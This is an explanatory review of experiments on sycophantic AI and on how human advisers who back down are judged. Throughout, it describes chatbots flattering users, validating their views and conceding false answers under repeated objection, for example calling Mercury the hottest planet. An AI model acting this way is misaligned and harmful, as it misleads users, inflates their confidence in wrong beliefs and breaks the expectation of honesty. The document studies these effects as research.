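Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured changes in confidence as well as changes of mind in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. Each of their 304 American participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. For each one, they set a slider between 0% (certainly false, or completely disagree) and 100%, read an AI message, and set the slider again. The slider couldn't be left at 50%, so everyone had to take a side.

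To score the change, Wu and colleagues subtracted 50 from each rating, which gives a belief x that is positive on one side and negative on the other. They wrote the AI's stance as a, either +1 or −1:

belief shift = a · (x after − x before)

Someone who moves from 70% to 85% after the AI calls a claim true has a shift of +15. If the AI calls it false and they drop to 40%, the shift is +30, and they have also changed sides. Wu and colleagues sorted the responses into five kinds:

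| Kind of response | What happened | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement | The AI agreed and the participant became surer | 28.7% |
| Flip | The AI disagreed and the participant changed sides | 21.0% |
| Weakening | The AI disagreed and the participant became less sure | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | The slider stayed where it was | 22.1% |
| Deviation | The participant moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

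Reinforcement was the most common effect, but the AI also had more chances to reinforce, since it agreed with participants on 63.3% of the factual claims and 50% of the opinions. People became surer in about 51% of the cases where the AI agreed with them, and moved towards its position in about 69% of the cases where it disagreed.

Misreadings help explain the 19.3% of responses that moved away from the AI. Participants mistook which side the AI was on in nearly 10% of trials. In those trials 75% of responses counted as deviations, against 13% when the participant had understood the message. Even a one-point slip on the slider also counts as a deviation.

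For false beliefs, a bigger limitation of the study is that the AI never endorsed a false factual claim. It was always right about facts, although participants didn't know that. The shares in the table also pool facts with opinions. Wu and colleagues show that agreement often raises confidence when the claim is true and the message cites a source for it. False endorsements may have a similar effect, because they can look just as authoritative to someone who can't check them. The effect may be somewhat smaller, though, given the students who resisted false answers more than true ones.

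Disagreement from an AI can also leave people less sure of themselves. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes a test with 440 people in which participants were less confident when AI advice contradicted them. The drop was larger among those who rejected the advice. Because these are the people who would object, a user who objects to an AI's answer may already be less sure than they sound.

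Comparisons between agreement and disagreement are biased because someone who is 90% sure can gain at most 10 points from agreement but lose far more from disagreement. In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, belief moved about 25 points less towards the AI when participants thought it agreed with them, and this limit probably explains a good part of that gap. Odds are a fairer measure. A rise from 90% to 95% takes the odds from 9 to 19, the same proportional increase as going from 50% to 68%. People who give very high ratings also tend to give slightly lower ones when asked again, whatever happened in between, so researchers need a comparison group that saw no AI message.

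Both problems hide the effect of agreement, so little or no rise in confidence among people who were already sure is weak evidence that endorsement is harmless.

A study can also find no difference in mean confidence between an agreeable assistant and an honest one even though the agreeable one did harm. For example, 100 people might each be 70% sure of their answer when half of them are wrong. An agreeable assistant raises everyone's confidence to 80%. An honest assistant raises the 50 who are right to 95% and persuades the other 50 to switch to the right answer, with 65% confidence. Mean confidence is 80% in both cases, but the agreeable assistant has made 50 people surer of a wrong answer, while everyone who used the honest one now has the right answer. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.34 for the agreeable assistant's group and 0.06 for the honest one's.

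Higher confidence isn't always a bad sign, because sycophantic advice can leave people both surer and more accurate. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested improved people's accuracy by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, and people were also more confident that they had decided well. That average could hide losses among people who initially leaned towards the wrong answer.

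### More extreme opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some talked to a chatbot without special instructions, some to one that validated their view, and some to one that questioned it. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and asking about abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

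The validating chatbot increased both the extremity of people's opinions and their certainty, and the questioning chatbot reduced both. Extremity is how far an opinion lies from the middle of the scale, and certainty is how sure the person is that the opinion is right, so someone can be quite certain of a moderate view.

A false concession usually starts with "You're right, I apologise" and then explains why Mercury is the hottest planet. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, suggests that the explanation does more than the apology to make people surer of the false belief. The researchers had some validating chatbots supply facts for the participant's side and others offer only validation, and they split the questioning chatbots in the same way. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain participants' views were, while validation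 mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

The evidence on flattery is mixed. Jones and colleagues found that, of all the strategies their persuaders used, flattering the student was most strongly correlated with success. But the study didn't assign flattery at random, and persuaders may flatter more once a student starts to agree. Conlon and Schwardmann's randomised comparison found no sign that flattery helps people accept unwelcome information. This result deserves the most weight because the comparison was randomised. It also fits the number puzzle, where the chatbot's examples mattered but its enthusiasm apparently didn't.

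The main counter-evidence concerns ordinary chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, and that explicitly sycophantic or challenging models shifted them only sometimes. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions after talking to agreeable, ordinary or accuracy-first chatbots, though the accuracy-first chatbot was more likely than the ordinary one to reduce their confidence. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

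This is good evidence that a short chat with a standard model doesn't usually make people more extreme, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of false concessions. A standard model that agrees on some points and disagrees on others may have no effect on average, but when it abandons a right answer and starts arguing for the user's wrong one, it behaves much more like the chatbots that Rathje and colleagues told to take the participant's side.

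Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to think they were better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. No more than half of any group can be above its median, so if most members place themselves above it, some of them must be wrong, though we can't tell which ones.

### A stronger sense of being in the right

People's beliefs seem to shift most easily when the question is about themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 Americans considered personal conflicts. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time. Participants read a reply that either affirmed what they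 had done or agreed with the forum, then rated how far they were in the right from 1 to 7. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical.

Cheng and colleagues report the differences between the groups and the percentage changes, from which one can work out the approximate averages:

| Experiment | People | Rating after criticism | Rating after affirmation |
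| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

A gap of one to two points on a seven-point scale is large for a single reply or a short chat. Participants who got affirmation were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants in the critical condition apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. Neither the warmth of the reply nor the label saying who wrote it significantly affected how right people felt.

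It's less clear how much of the gap comes from affirmation. Every experiment compared affirmation with criticism, so affirmation may have raised people's sense of being right, criticism may have lowered it, or both. Criticism may account for much of the gap, since average ratings after affirmation were similar in every experiment (5.1 to 5.3), while those after criticism ranged from 3.3 to 4.2. The gap was smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people are harder to persuade about a conflict they were actually in. But the conflicts also differed between experiments, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

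A neutral reply would have settled the matter if people had read it as neutral, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Likewise, in an experiment on false concessions, if an assistant gives a noncommittal answer to the objection about Mercury, some users will probably think it has given in.

The only verdict on the imagined dilemmas is the opinion of an online forum, and there is none for the real quarrels, so some of the participants who came away surer that they were right may have been correct. The likely mechanism still applies to factual mistakes. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view significantly less often, so people again heard one side. In a false concession, the missing side is the correct answer, though the user has already heard it once.

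### Does it matter that the user had to argue for it?

That first answer may make the later agreement more convincing, because the user had to argue for it, or less convincing, because the AI reversed itself. None of the experiments above compares a concession with immediate agreement, but several provide relevant evidence.

In the experiment that labelled replies as human or AI, affirmation raised participants' sense of being right more when they saw the adviser as objective. An assistant that first disagrees shows that it doesn't agree with everything, so its later agreement might be more persuasive. Yet participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. A user might therefore take "Venus" as a sign of bias and the concession as a return to fairness, which would also make the concession persuasive, but for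 a worse reason. Neither finding is about an assistant that changes its answer. In the first experiment, people who already felt they were right may also have been quicker to call an agreeable adviser objective.

The right answer also corrects some users before they object. In the fact-checking task, 36.7% of participants' first judgments were wrong, and a single correct message reduced this to 20.0%, removing nearly half of the errors. Many people who would have had their mistake instantly endorsed will therefore never receive a false concession, because the first answer will have convinced them. Those who do object are likely to be the ones who held the mistake most firmly, since Wu and colleagues found that people with strong initial beliefs moved less. A researcher who simply compared them with people who got instant agreement could easily mistake this difference in stubbornness for an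 effect of the concession.

How an assistant concedes probably matters more than the concession itself. Across the whole third experiment by Jones and colleagues, one-line messages persuaded 17% of people, while conversations persuaded 42%. In the study by Wu and colleagues, messages that sounded unsure moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 15.6 for messages in a plain, neutral tone. A hesitant "you may be right" should therefore do less damage than a fluent explanation of why the planet closest to the Sun must be the hottest. That explanation is one-sided, like the information that made people more certain of their political opinions, but unlike that information, it is false.

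The measured effect of a concession also depends on which earlier belief it is compared with. Suppose a user starts out 70% sure that the answer is Mercury, falls to 50% when the AI says "Venus", objects anyway, and rises to 68% after the AI concedes. The concession has added 18 points of confidence in a false belief, but the user is slightly less sure than before the chat. Had the AI agreed instantly, the user might have gone from 70% to 78%. The concession would then have raised confidence by more than instant agreement, but left the user less sure of the false belief. This pattern is plausible because confidence drops among people who reject an AI's advice. Researchers who measured belief only before and after the whole conversation would conclude that the concession had no effect.

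## How do people judge human advisers who change their minds or sound unsure?

Psychologists studied how people take advice long before chatbots existed, usually with judge-advisor experiments. The participant, called the judge, estimates the answer to a question, sees advice from a real or invented adviser, and then makes a final estimate.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from ten photographs of their heads and shoulders. For each photograph, participants spread their confidence across ten-pound bands from 90 to 230 pounds. They then saw which band their adviser favoured and how sure the adviser was, and could revise their answer. Participants had reason to listen because the advisers had supposedly seen a picture of the whole body. More accurate estimates earned participants more tickets in a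 prize draw.

The standard measure of how far the advice moved someone is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first guesses 180 pounds, the adviser says 150, and the judge settles on 165. The weight of advice is (165 − 180) / (150 − 180) = 0.5, because the judge moved halfway to the adviser's figure. A judge who ignored the advice would score 0, and one who adopted it fully would score 1. Sah and colleagues used absolute values, so a judge who reacted against the advice and moved up to 195 would also score 0.5, whereas the formula above gives −0.5. A study of users who object to advice should keep the signs, since some of those users may move away from it.

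The formula stops working when the adviser concedes, because the advice then equals the judge's first estimate and the bottom of the fraction is zero. Researchers could instead measure how much weight the judge still gives the original advice. If a judge who has moved to 165 pounds objects, the adviser switches to 180, and the judge ends at 177, that weight drops from 0.5 to 0.1. If the judge ends at 185, the weight is −0.17, meaning the judge is further from the adviser's first answer than before the exchange began.

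Asking people for a first estimate can make them less responsive to later information. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, had 54 people estimate the number of peas in a bowl, which held 3,000. Some wrote down an estimate and saw the experimenter record it, while the rest only looked at the bowl. All of them then learned that an earlier group's average guess was 2,615. Those who had already written an estimate gave final answers significantly further from 2,615. Similarly, a user who tells a chatbot that Mercury is the hottest planet, and then repeats the claim as an objection, has committed to it twice.

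### Confidence persuades until someone checks it

People often treat a confident manner as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the reasonably well-calibrated one, and the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed.

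A visible mistake can reverse this preference. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* that an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In a case described in *The Psychologist*, participants found the confident one of two witnesses to a car accident more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. Participants then found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that people assume confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match.

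Sah and colleagues tested both ideas by varying confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure and unsure ones about 30%. For five photographs in a row, advisers were either right every time or wrong by two to four bands. A second experiment with 377 people also varied whether participants found out how accurate the advice had been. The table gives the average credibility ratings, where higher is better:

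| What participants could see | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, adviser shown to be right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| First experiment, adviser shown to be wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Second experiment, adviser shown to be right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Second experiment, adviser shown to be wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Second experiment, no feedback | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Without feedback, confidence also strongly affected what people did. They moved 93% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was confident and 60% when the adviser was unsure, whether or not the advice was right. When feedback was free, accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones, and confidence no longer had a significant effect.

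A third group in the second experiment could give up one lottery ticket to find out how accurate the advice was. Among those with an unsure adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Most chatbot use is similar. Someone arguing with an assistant about which planet is hottest could look up the answer, but that takes some effort, and they are probably least likely to do it when the assistant sounds sure.

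A false concession also gives the user false feedback about the assistant. The assistant confidently said "Venus" and then called that a mistake, so the user may remember it as a confident error. In the first experiment by Sah and colleagues, advisers who had been wrong on the first five photographs still had less influence on the last five, when all of the advice was right. A user who wrongly thinks the assistant made a mistake might discount its later correct answers in the same way. That harm would be separate from leaving the user sure about Mercury, and researchers who only asked about planets wouldn't detect it.

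How credible people found an adviser only roughly predicted how far they followed the advice. The correlation was 0.44 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second.

However, *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. It also reports that advisers can seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as they also vary it more from one prediction to the next. This is likely because people accept doubt when it seems to match the difficulty of the question. An assistant fits this pattern if it is sure about Venus and unsure about next month's share prices, but not if it becomes unsure about Venus because someone disagreed, since the disagreement doesn't make the question harder.

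### Consistency looks like skill

People also judge advisers by how consistent their answers are. In another experiment by Falk and Zimmermann, 64 participants each estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. Another 32 participants each hired one of two estimators for a third task and were paid according to that person's accuracy. They saw only how far apart each candidate's two estimates were. Three-quarters hired the more consistent candidate. Estimators whose answers differed by five or less were hired about 70% of the time, compared with about 22% for those whose answers differed by more than 31.

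Choosing this way made sense only when the estimators didn't know that someone would be choosing between them. In a control group of 72 people whom nobody was judging, those with more consistent answers were also more accurate (the gap between their two answers correlated at 0.43 with their total error). People who knew they would be compared kept their second answer close to their first. Their average gap was 17, against 54 in the control group, and it no longer predicted accuracy. The published article, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), concludes that consistency is associated with skill and that people therefore value it.

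An assistant's firmness can lose its value as evidence in the same way. If it never changed its first answer, no matter what users said, sticking to "Venus" would not show that Venus was right.

These estimators also differ from an assistant facing an objection because nobody challenged them between their two answers. Their inconsistency looked like guesswork, but an adviser who changes an answer after hearing something new may just be taking it into account.

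### When backing down makes a good impression

Refusing to change one's mind can look foolish when the new information is good. In *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, John, Jeong and colleagues (2019) asked 311 people to imagine being investors at a pitch competition. A moderator, described as a very successful entrepreneur, pointed out that one contestant had left out labour costs, so his projected profits should have been 5% lower. Participants then read either that the contestant had corrected the figures or that he had insisted they were right.

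On seven-point scales, participants rated the contestant who backed down as more intelligent than the one who didn't (5.1 against 4.0) but less confident (4.5 against 5.7). They were also more willing to let him advance. How much observers mind someone seeming less confident depends on what they want from that person. In another experiment, participants chose between two people who had each heard evidence against their position, one of whom had backed down. When choosing an engineer, 73% preferred the one who had backed down, but only 49% did when choosing a motivational speaker.

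The reason for the change can reverse the verdict. John and colleagues also asked 645 people to judge someone who had said whether capital punishment deters crime and had then met a contradiction. In one version, the question was about the evidence, and the contradiction came from a research study. In the other, the question was about personal opinion, and the contradiction was just another participant's answer. These were the average ratings of the person's judgment:

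| What contradicted the person | Backed down | Held firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A research study | 4.72 | 3.81 |
| Another participant's opinion | 3.74 | 4.60 |

Backing down made the person look much less confident in both versions. It made them look more intelligent and more likeable when a study had contradicted them, and less so when another participant had. The experiment changed the question and the contradiction together, so it can't show which mattered more. The results do fit older research cited by John and colleagues, in which observers thought people who resisted persuasion on matters of taste were more intelligent than people who gave in.

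A false concession falls between the two versions, because the hottest planet is a question of fact but the assistant has heard only someone's opinion about it. An onlooker who knows the answer would probably think the assistant had given in to insistence. The user, who believes that being closest to the Sun settles the matter, would think it had responded to a good argument. The same reply could therefore raise the user's opinion of the assistant and lower the onlooker's.

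People seem to judge a change of mind more harshly when the original position was a moral one. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) compared leaders who had taken a moral stance with leaders who had taken a pragmatic one. Audiences saw the moral stance as a stronger commitment that leaders shouldn't break, and saw those who broke it as hypocrites. According to the University of Utah, the scenarios concerned the death penalty and same-sex marriage, and leaders who took a moral stance looked inspiring at first but worse once they changed their minds. SPSP's *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?* advises people who change a moral position to describe the compelling arguments that persuaded them, because a less surprising reversal seems less hypocritical, though they will still look like hypocrites.

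The results on backing down need independent replication. Amabile and Kaplan (2022), in *Report of Inquiry Committee Concerning Allegations against Dr. Francesca Gino*, examined four allegations of research misconduct related to Gino's work. Gino co-wrote the paper on backing down with three others. The Many Co-Authors project now collects information about where the data in all her joint papers came from. An inquiry into an author isn't evidence against these particular studies, but this section relies heavily on them.

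### When the observer is the one who objected

In most of these experiments, participants watched or read about a change of mind that someone else had caused, and they knew, or had good reason to think, that the objection was right. A user who receives a false concession has caused the change themselves, and only believes that their objection was right.

The real pitch competition that inspired the imaginary one comes closer. John and colleagues studied transcripts in which 84 entrepreneurs answered questions from a panel of investors, who sometimes contradicted their claims and also decided who reached the final. Only 20 entrepreneurs backed down. The reported figures imply that 11 of them reached the final (55%), against 11 of the 64 who didn't back down (17%), so those who backed down were about three times as likely to get through. The paper describes them as 5.87 times more likely, but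 that is a ratio of odds.

People may well reward someone for yielding to them, but the contest doesn't establish that the investors did so. The entrepreneurs chose whether to back down, and those who did may have been better at business in other ways. The investors were also experienced, and many of their objections were probably sound. Accepting a sound objection improved the plan, so the investors could have been rewarding the improvement rather than the entrepreneur's deference.

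The user who objected may judge a concession more kindly than an onlooker would. They have just argued for Mercury and, with no other way to check the answer, may take agreement as a sign of accuracy. People in experiments by Rathje and colleagues also saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased. Among onlookers, though, simply liking the new position doesn't seem to explain their judgments. In the capital punishment study, the results held when John and colleagues accounted for participants' own views on the death penalty. Those participants hadn't argued with anyone, so their pride wasn't at stake.

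Research on human advisers thus supports two conflicting predictions about how the user will judge the assistant. The work on backing down suggests the assistant will seem more intelligent because it responded to what the user takes to be a fact, but the work on confident errors suggests it will seem less credible because it was sure of something it now calls wrong. Which effect is stronger may depend on how confident the assistant's first answer sounded. In both experiments by Sah and colleagues, wrong advisers who had sounded unsure scored about 0.6 points higher than those who had sounded confident. An assistant that said "I think it's Venus" might therefore lose less credibility by conceding than one that said "It's definitely Venus". Researchers could test this by varying only the wording of the first answer.

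### Do people judge AI advisers in the same way?

People judge how confident a machine is by some of the same cues they use for humans, but they start from different expectations. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments, with 52 to 113 participants in each after exclusions. In the first, participants watched another agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident it had seemed from 0 to 100. The agent was supposedly either another person or a robot, but the same rules generated the behaviour of both. On average, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46.

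The gap was 12 points when both agents answered at machine-like speed, and 9 points when Colombatto and Fleming called the machine a computer algorithm and removed its picture. It was only 4 points on a general-knowledge quiz about which of two countries had more people. There was no significant overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

These differences suggest that people think a machine is more confident when they expect it to be good at the task. The last experiment tested this by first showing participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The two then performed equally well, but participants still rated the previously better one about 4 points more confident. This suggests that people who come to expect more accuracy from AI will also think it is more confident when it gives the same answer.

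They also act on this difference. The fifth experiment was a judge-advisor experiment with only two possible answers: participants chose one, saw the advice, and could then switch. When the advice disagreed with them, they switched about 30% of the time overall, and the odds of switching were roughly four times as high when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm. An assistant's "Venus" may therefore persuade more users than the same answer from a stranger. But users who still object will have heard a confident answer, and if the assistant then concedes, they may conclude that it was confidently wrong.

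The speed of a concession could affect how confident it sounds. Colombatto and Fleming's participants thought that agents who answered faster were more confident, especially when the agent was a robot rather than a person. People usually hesitate before giving up a position, whereas a chatbot can produce "You're absolutely right" immediately and as fluently as its first answer. Backing down may therefore reduce a chatbot's perceived confidence less than it reduced people's in the study by John and colleagues. This is a guess, because the agents in Colombatto and Fleming's study never spoke, gave reasons or changed their answers. Regular users may also learn that a chatbot replies quickly whatever it says.

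The findings about character apply least well to AI assistants. Audiences call a politician a hypocrite because they think the politician made a commitment, and users may not believe that a chatbot can make one. People also risk embarrassment when they back down in front of others. In an experiment with 816 people, John and colleagues found that 56% changed their stance after contrary evidence when one stranger would see the decision, and 51% when 20 strangers would. Offering to pay them for looking intelligent rather than confident made no detectable difference, which suggests that many were protecting their pride.

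When a person confidently contradicts someone and then gives way, the listener can reasonably suspect that it took a good argument to overcome the embarrassment of backing down. A chatbot has no such embarrassment, so a user who draws the same conclusion about it will underestimate how easily a bad argument can change its answer. This mistake caused most of the harm in the worked example about Mercury.

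## Do users trust an assistant that yields more than one that holds firm?

People usually say they trust an assistant that takes their side at least as much as one that doesn't, and often more. But nearly all of this evidence comes from conversations about opinions. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), which used factual questions, people trusted the agreeable assistant less. A false concession is also about a fact, but a user who is sure the answer is Mercury and doesn't plan to look it up can judge the assistant only by how it behaves in the argument.

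Researchers also define a firm assistant in different ways. The assistant may keep giving both sides of a question, challenge weak reasoning, or oppose whatever the participant says. None of these experiments includes a false concession, so we have to infer how people would react to one from how they react to agreement and disagreement.

### Agreement with and without compliments

An assistant that says "You're absolutely right, Mercury is the hottest" both changes its position and compliments the user. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated the two. Their 224 American participants each spent about six minutes discussing self-driving cars with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. They chose the subject because it divided people in a pretest, with 45% positive and 40% negative.

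Every chatbot opened with a neutral overview of benefits and risks, then asked for the participant's view. Half of the chatbots then adapted their stance, giving supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks. The other half kept presenting both, regardless of the participant's view. Sun and Wang also varied the chatbot's manner, which made four groups. Complimentary chatbots used phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", while neutral ones kept to a formal, factual style.

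Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the chatbot had seemed, for example whether it was pretending in order to please its users. These are the averages on a seven-point scale, where higher means more authentic:

| Manner | Adapted to the participant | Gave both sides throughout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adapting lowered perceived authenticity by 0.48 points when the chatbot was complimentary and raised it by 0.38 points when it was neutral. These effects nearly cancel out, so a study that ignored the chatbot's manner would have shown almost no effect of adapting (3.82 with adapting, 3.87 without).

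Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal at face value but suspect a motive when agreement and praise arrive together. Participants' comments fit this. Twenty-six people whose chatbot both complimented them and adapted to their views were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". Another man had a neutral chatbot that was instructed to agree with him whatever he said. He thought it agreed because he was making good points, not because of its programming.

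The evidence for the crossover is weak, however. The interaction between stance and manner is significant (p = 0.033), but going by the reported standard errors, either of the two gaps, taken alone, could easily be due to chance. Participants also hardly noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report that this difference is significant too, which is hard to reconcile with a standard error of 0.11 on each average. The experiment needs repeating with flattery that participants clearly notice.

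### From authenticity to trust

Sun and Wang estimated the effects on trust through mediation analysis, which splits an effect into two steps:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is how much the chatbot's behaviour changed a feeling in the participants, and b is how much trust rose or fell with that feeling. The researchers measured three kinds of trust: the belief that the chatbot is reliable and competent (cognitive trust), a sense of an emotional bond with it (affective trust), and the intention to keep using it.

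| Route to trust | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to keep using |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapting made people less irritated and resistant | +0.25 | −0.01 | +0.15 |
| Compliments made the chatbot feel more like a person | +0.16 | +0.27 | +0.17 |
| Adapting seemed less authentic with compliments than without | −0.16 | −0.14 | −0.12 |

All of these except −0.01 are distinguishable from zero. The last row shows how much compliments changed the effect that adapting had on trust through authenticity.

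Sun and Wang conclude that complimentary chatbots lost trust by adapting, but their figures show only that they lost some trust by seeming inauthentic. Adapting also made people less irritated, and the estimated gain in cognitive trust from that is larger than the loss. We can't simply add the estimates, because they come from separate analyses, and the paper doesn't give the average trust in each of the four groups. It's therefore unclear whether the complimentary chatbot that adapted ended up with more or less trust than the one that gave both sides.

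Mediation analysis also can't show whether people trusted the chatbot because it seemed authentic or the other way round. Sun and Wang randomised the chatbot's behaviour but not how authentic it seemed, so people may have called it authentic because they already trusted it.

Participants' attitudes hardly changed overall and, if anything, strengthened slightly less on average with adapting chatbots. The neutral, adapting chatbot might still have done the most to confirm people in their views. Of the participants who talked to it, 72.9% ended at least as firmly on their original side as they began, compared with 57.1% of those whose neutral chatbot gave both sides. Both figures include people whose attitude didn't change.

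This experiment only partly models a false concession. The chatbot shifted towards the user's view, but it gave up a balanced view rather than a correct answer, and it had never contradicted the user beforehand. If the crossover is real, it suggests that a plain "Yes, it's Mercury, because it is closest to the Sun" would seem more sincere than the same answer with added praise, and so would be harder to recognise as a false concession.

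### The assistant that kept its answers got lower ratings

Naveed and Fain compared an assistant's accuracy under pressure with how much people liked it. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, which they call personas:

- The objective persona judged claims on their merits and changed its position only for a good reason. Its instructions explained that a more forceful repetition is not new evidence.
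- The baseline persona had no added instructions.
- The soft-sycophantic persona led with agreement, raised concerns gently, and took any objection as a strong signal to move towards the user.
- The hard-sycophantic persona never told users that they were wrong, and backed down whenever they objected.

Naveed and Fain first tested the personas without human participants. A simulated user kept arguing against the model's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about things people commonly get wrong. All four personas scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary exam questions without this pressure, so the large differences in the first column below come from how they responded to being challenged. The other columns come from two studies with people.

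| Persona | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Discussions in which people changed their opinion | Discussions that lowered confidence | Average gain in writing score (0 to 5 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

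In the first of these studies, 200 people discussed three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to the same persona in all three discussions, which averaged between three and four exchanges, and then rated the persona on five-point scales.

People liked the objective persona least. It averaged 3.66 for treating their viewpoint with respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. In the adjusted comparisons, it trailed the other three by 0.7 to 0.8 points on respect and by 0.5 to 0.6 points on satisfaction. On trust, Naveed and Fain could establish only that it trailed the baseline, by 0.52 points.

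Trust didn't keep rising as the assistant became more willing to yield. Neither sycophantic persona was rated significantly higher than the baseline on any measure, even though the hard-sycophantic one abandoned nearly every right answer under pressure. This may be partly because the baseline already agreed with people often, and partly because its average rating of 4.26 out of 5 left little room for improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann, who studied advice on a much wider range of decisions, likewise found little evidence that users' choices push developers towards more distorting sycophancy. Making an ordinary assistant yield more often probably wouldn't make users trust it much more.

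It is harder to say whether users would trust the assistant less if it yielded less often. The objective persona was instructed to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise, and stop once it had made its point, which changed its tone as well as its willingness to disagree. Naveed and Fain stress that they didn't vary tone and agreement separately, so the low ratings could be a response to either. The gap was widest for respect, which looks more like a reaction to tone, but that is only a guess.

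Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The proposals in the discussion study had no right answer, so the people rating the personas never saw the objective one get a fact right that another got wrong. They therefore couldn't see its advantage, which was that it kept its correct answers under pressure. Naveed and Fain say their results don't mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers.

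The four personas changed people's opinions about equally often, but not in the same direction. Compared with the baseline, the objective persona left people 0.36 points less favourable to the proposals on a five-point scale. It also strengthened 19.0% of opinions, compared with 26% to 28% for the other three.

Users' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points after the discussions, with no significant difference between personas. The objective persona lowered confidence more often than the baseline did, but the numbers are small, roughly 20 discussions against 5. The hard-sycophantic persona, which challenged nobody, lowered it more often than the baseline but less often than the objective persona, so drops in confidence didn't simply become more common as the persona became firmer.

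In the second study, 198 participants drafted two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours, and revised each after at least two rounds of feedback from their persona. Participants with the objective persona added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 to 9 for the rest, although only the difference from the soft-sycophantic persona was significant. Blind grading by an AI showed no difference in final quality. People can evidently get useful help with an easy task like a complaint email from an assistant that rarely disagrees with them, but that is very different from a task where the assistant needs to correct them on a fact.

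### What happens when there is a right answer

Carro asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot, and gave a final answer. Half used the standard ChatGPT of the time, and the others used a version Carro customised to agree with whatever they said. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two.

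In the ChatGPT group, 47 of 50 people consulted the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 with the agreeable version. Reported trust rose among the people who used ChatGPT and fell among those who used the agreeable version.

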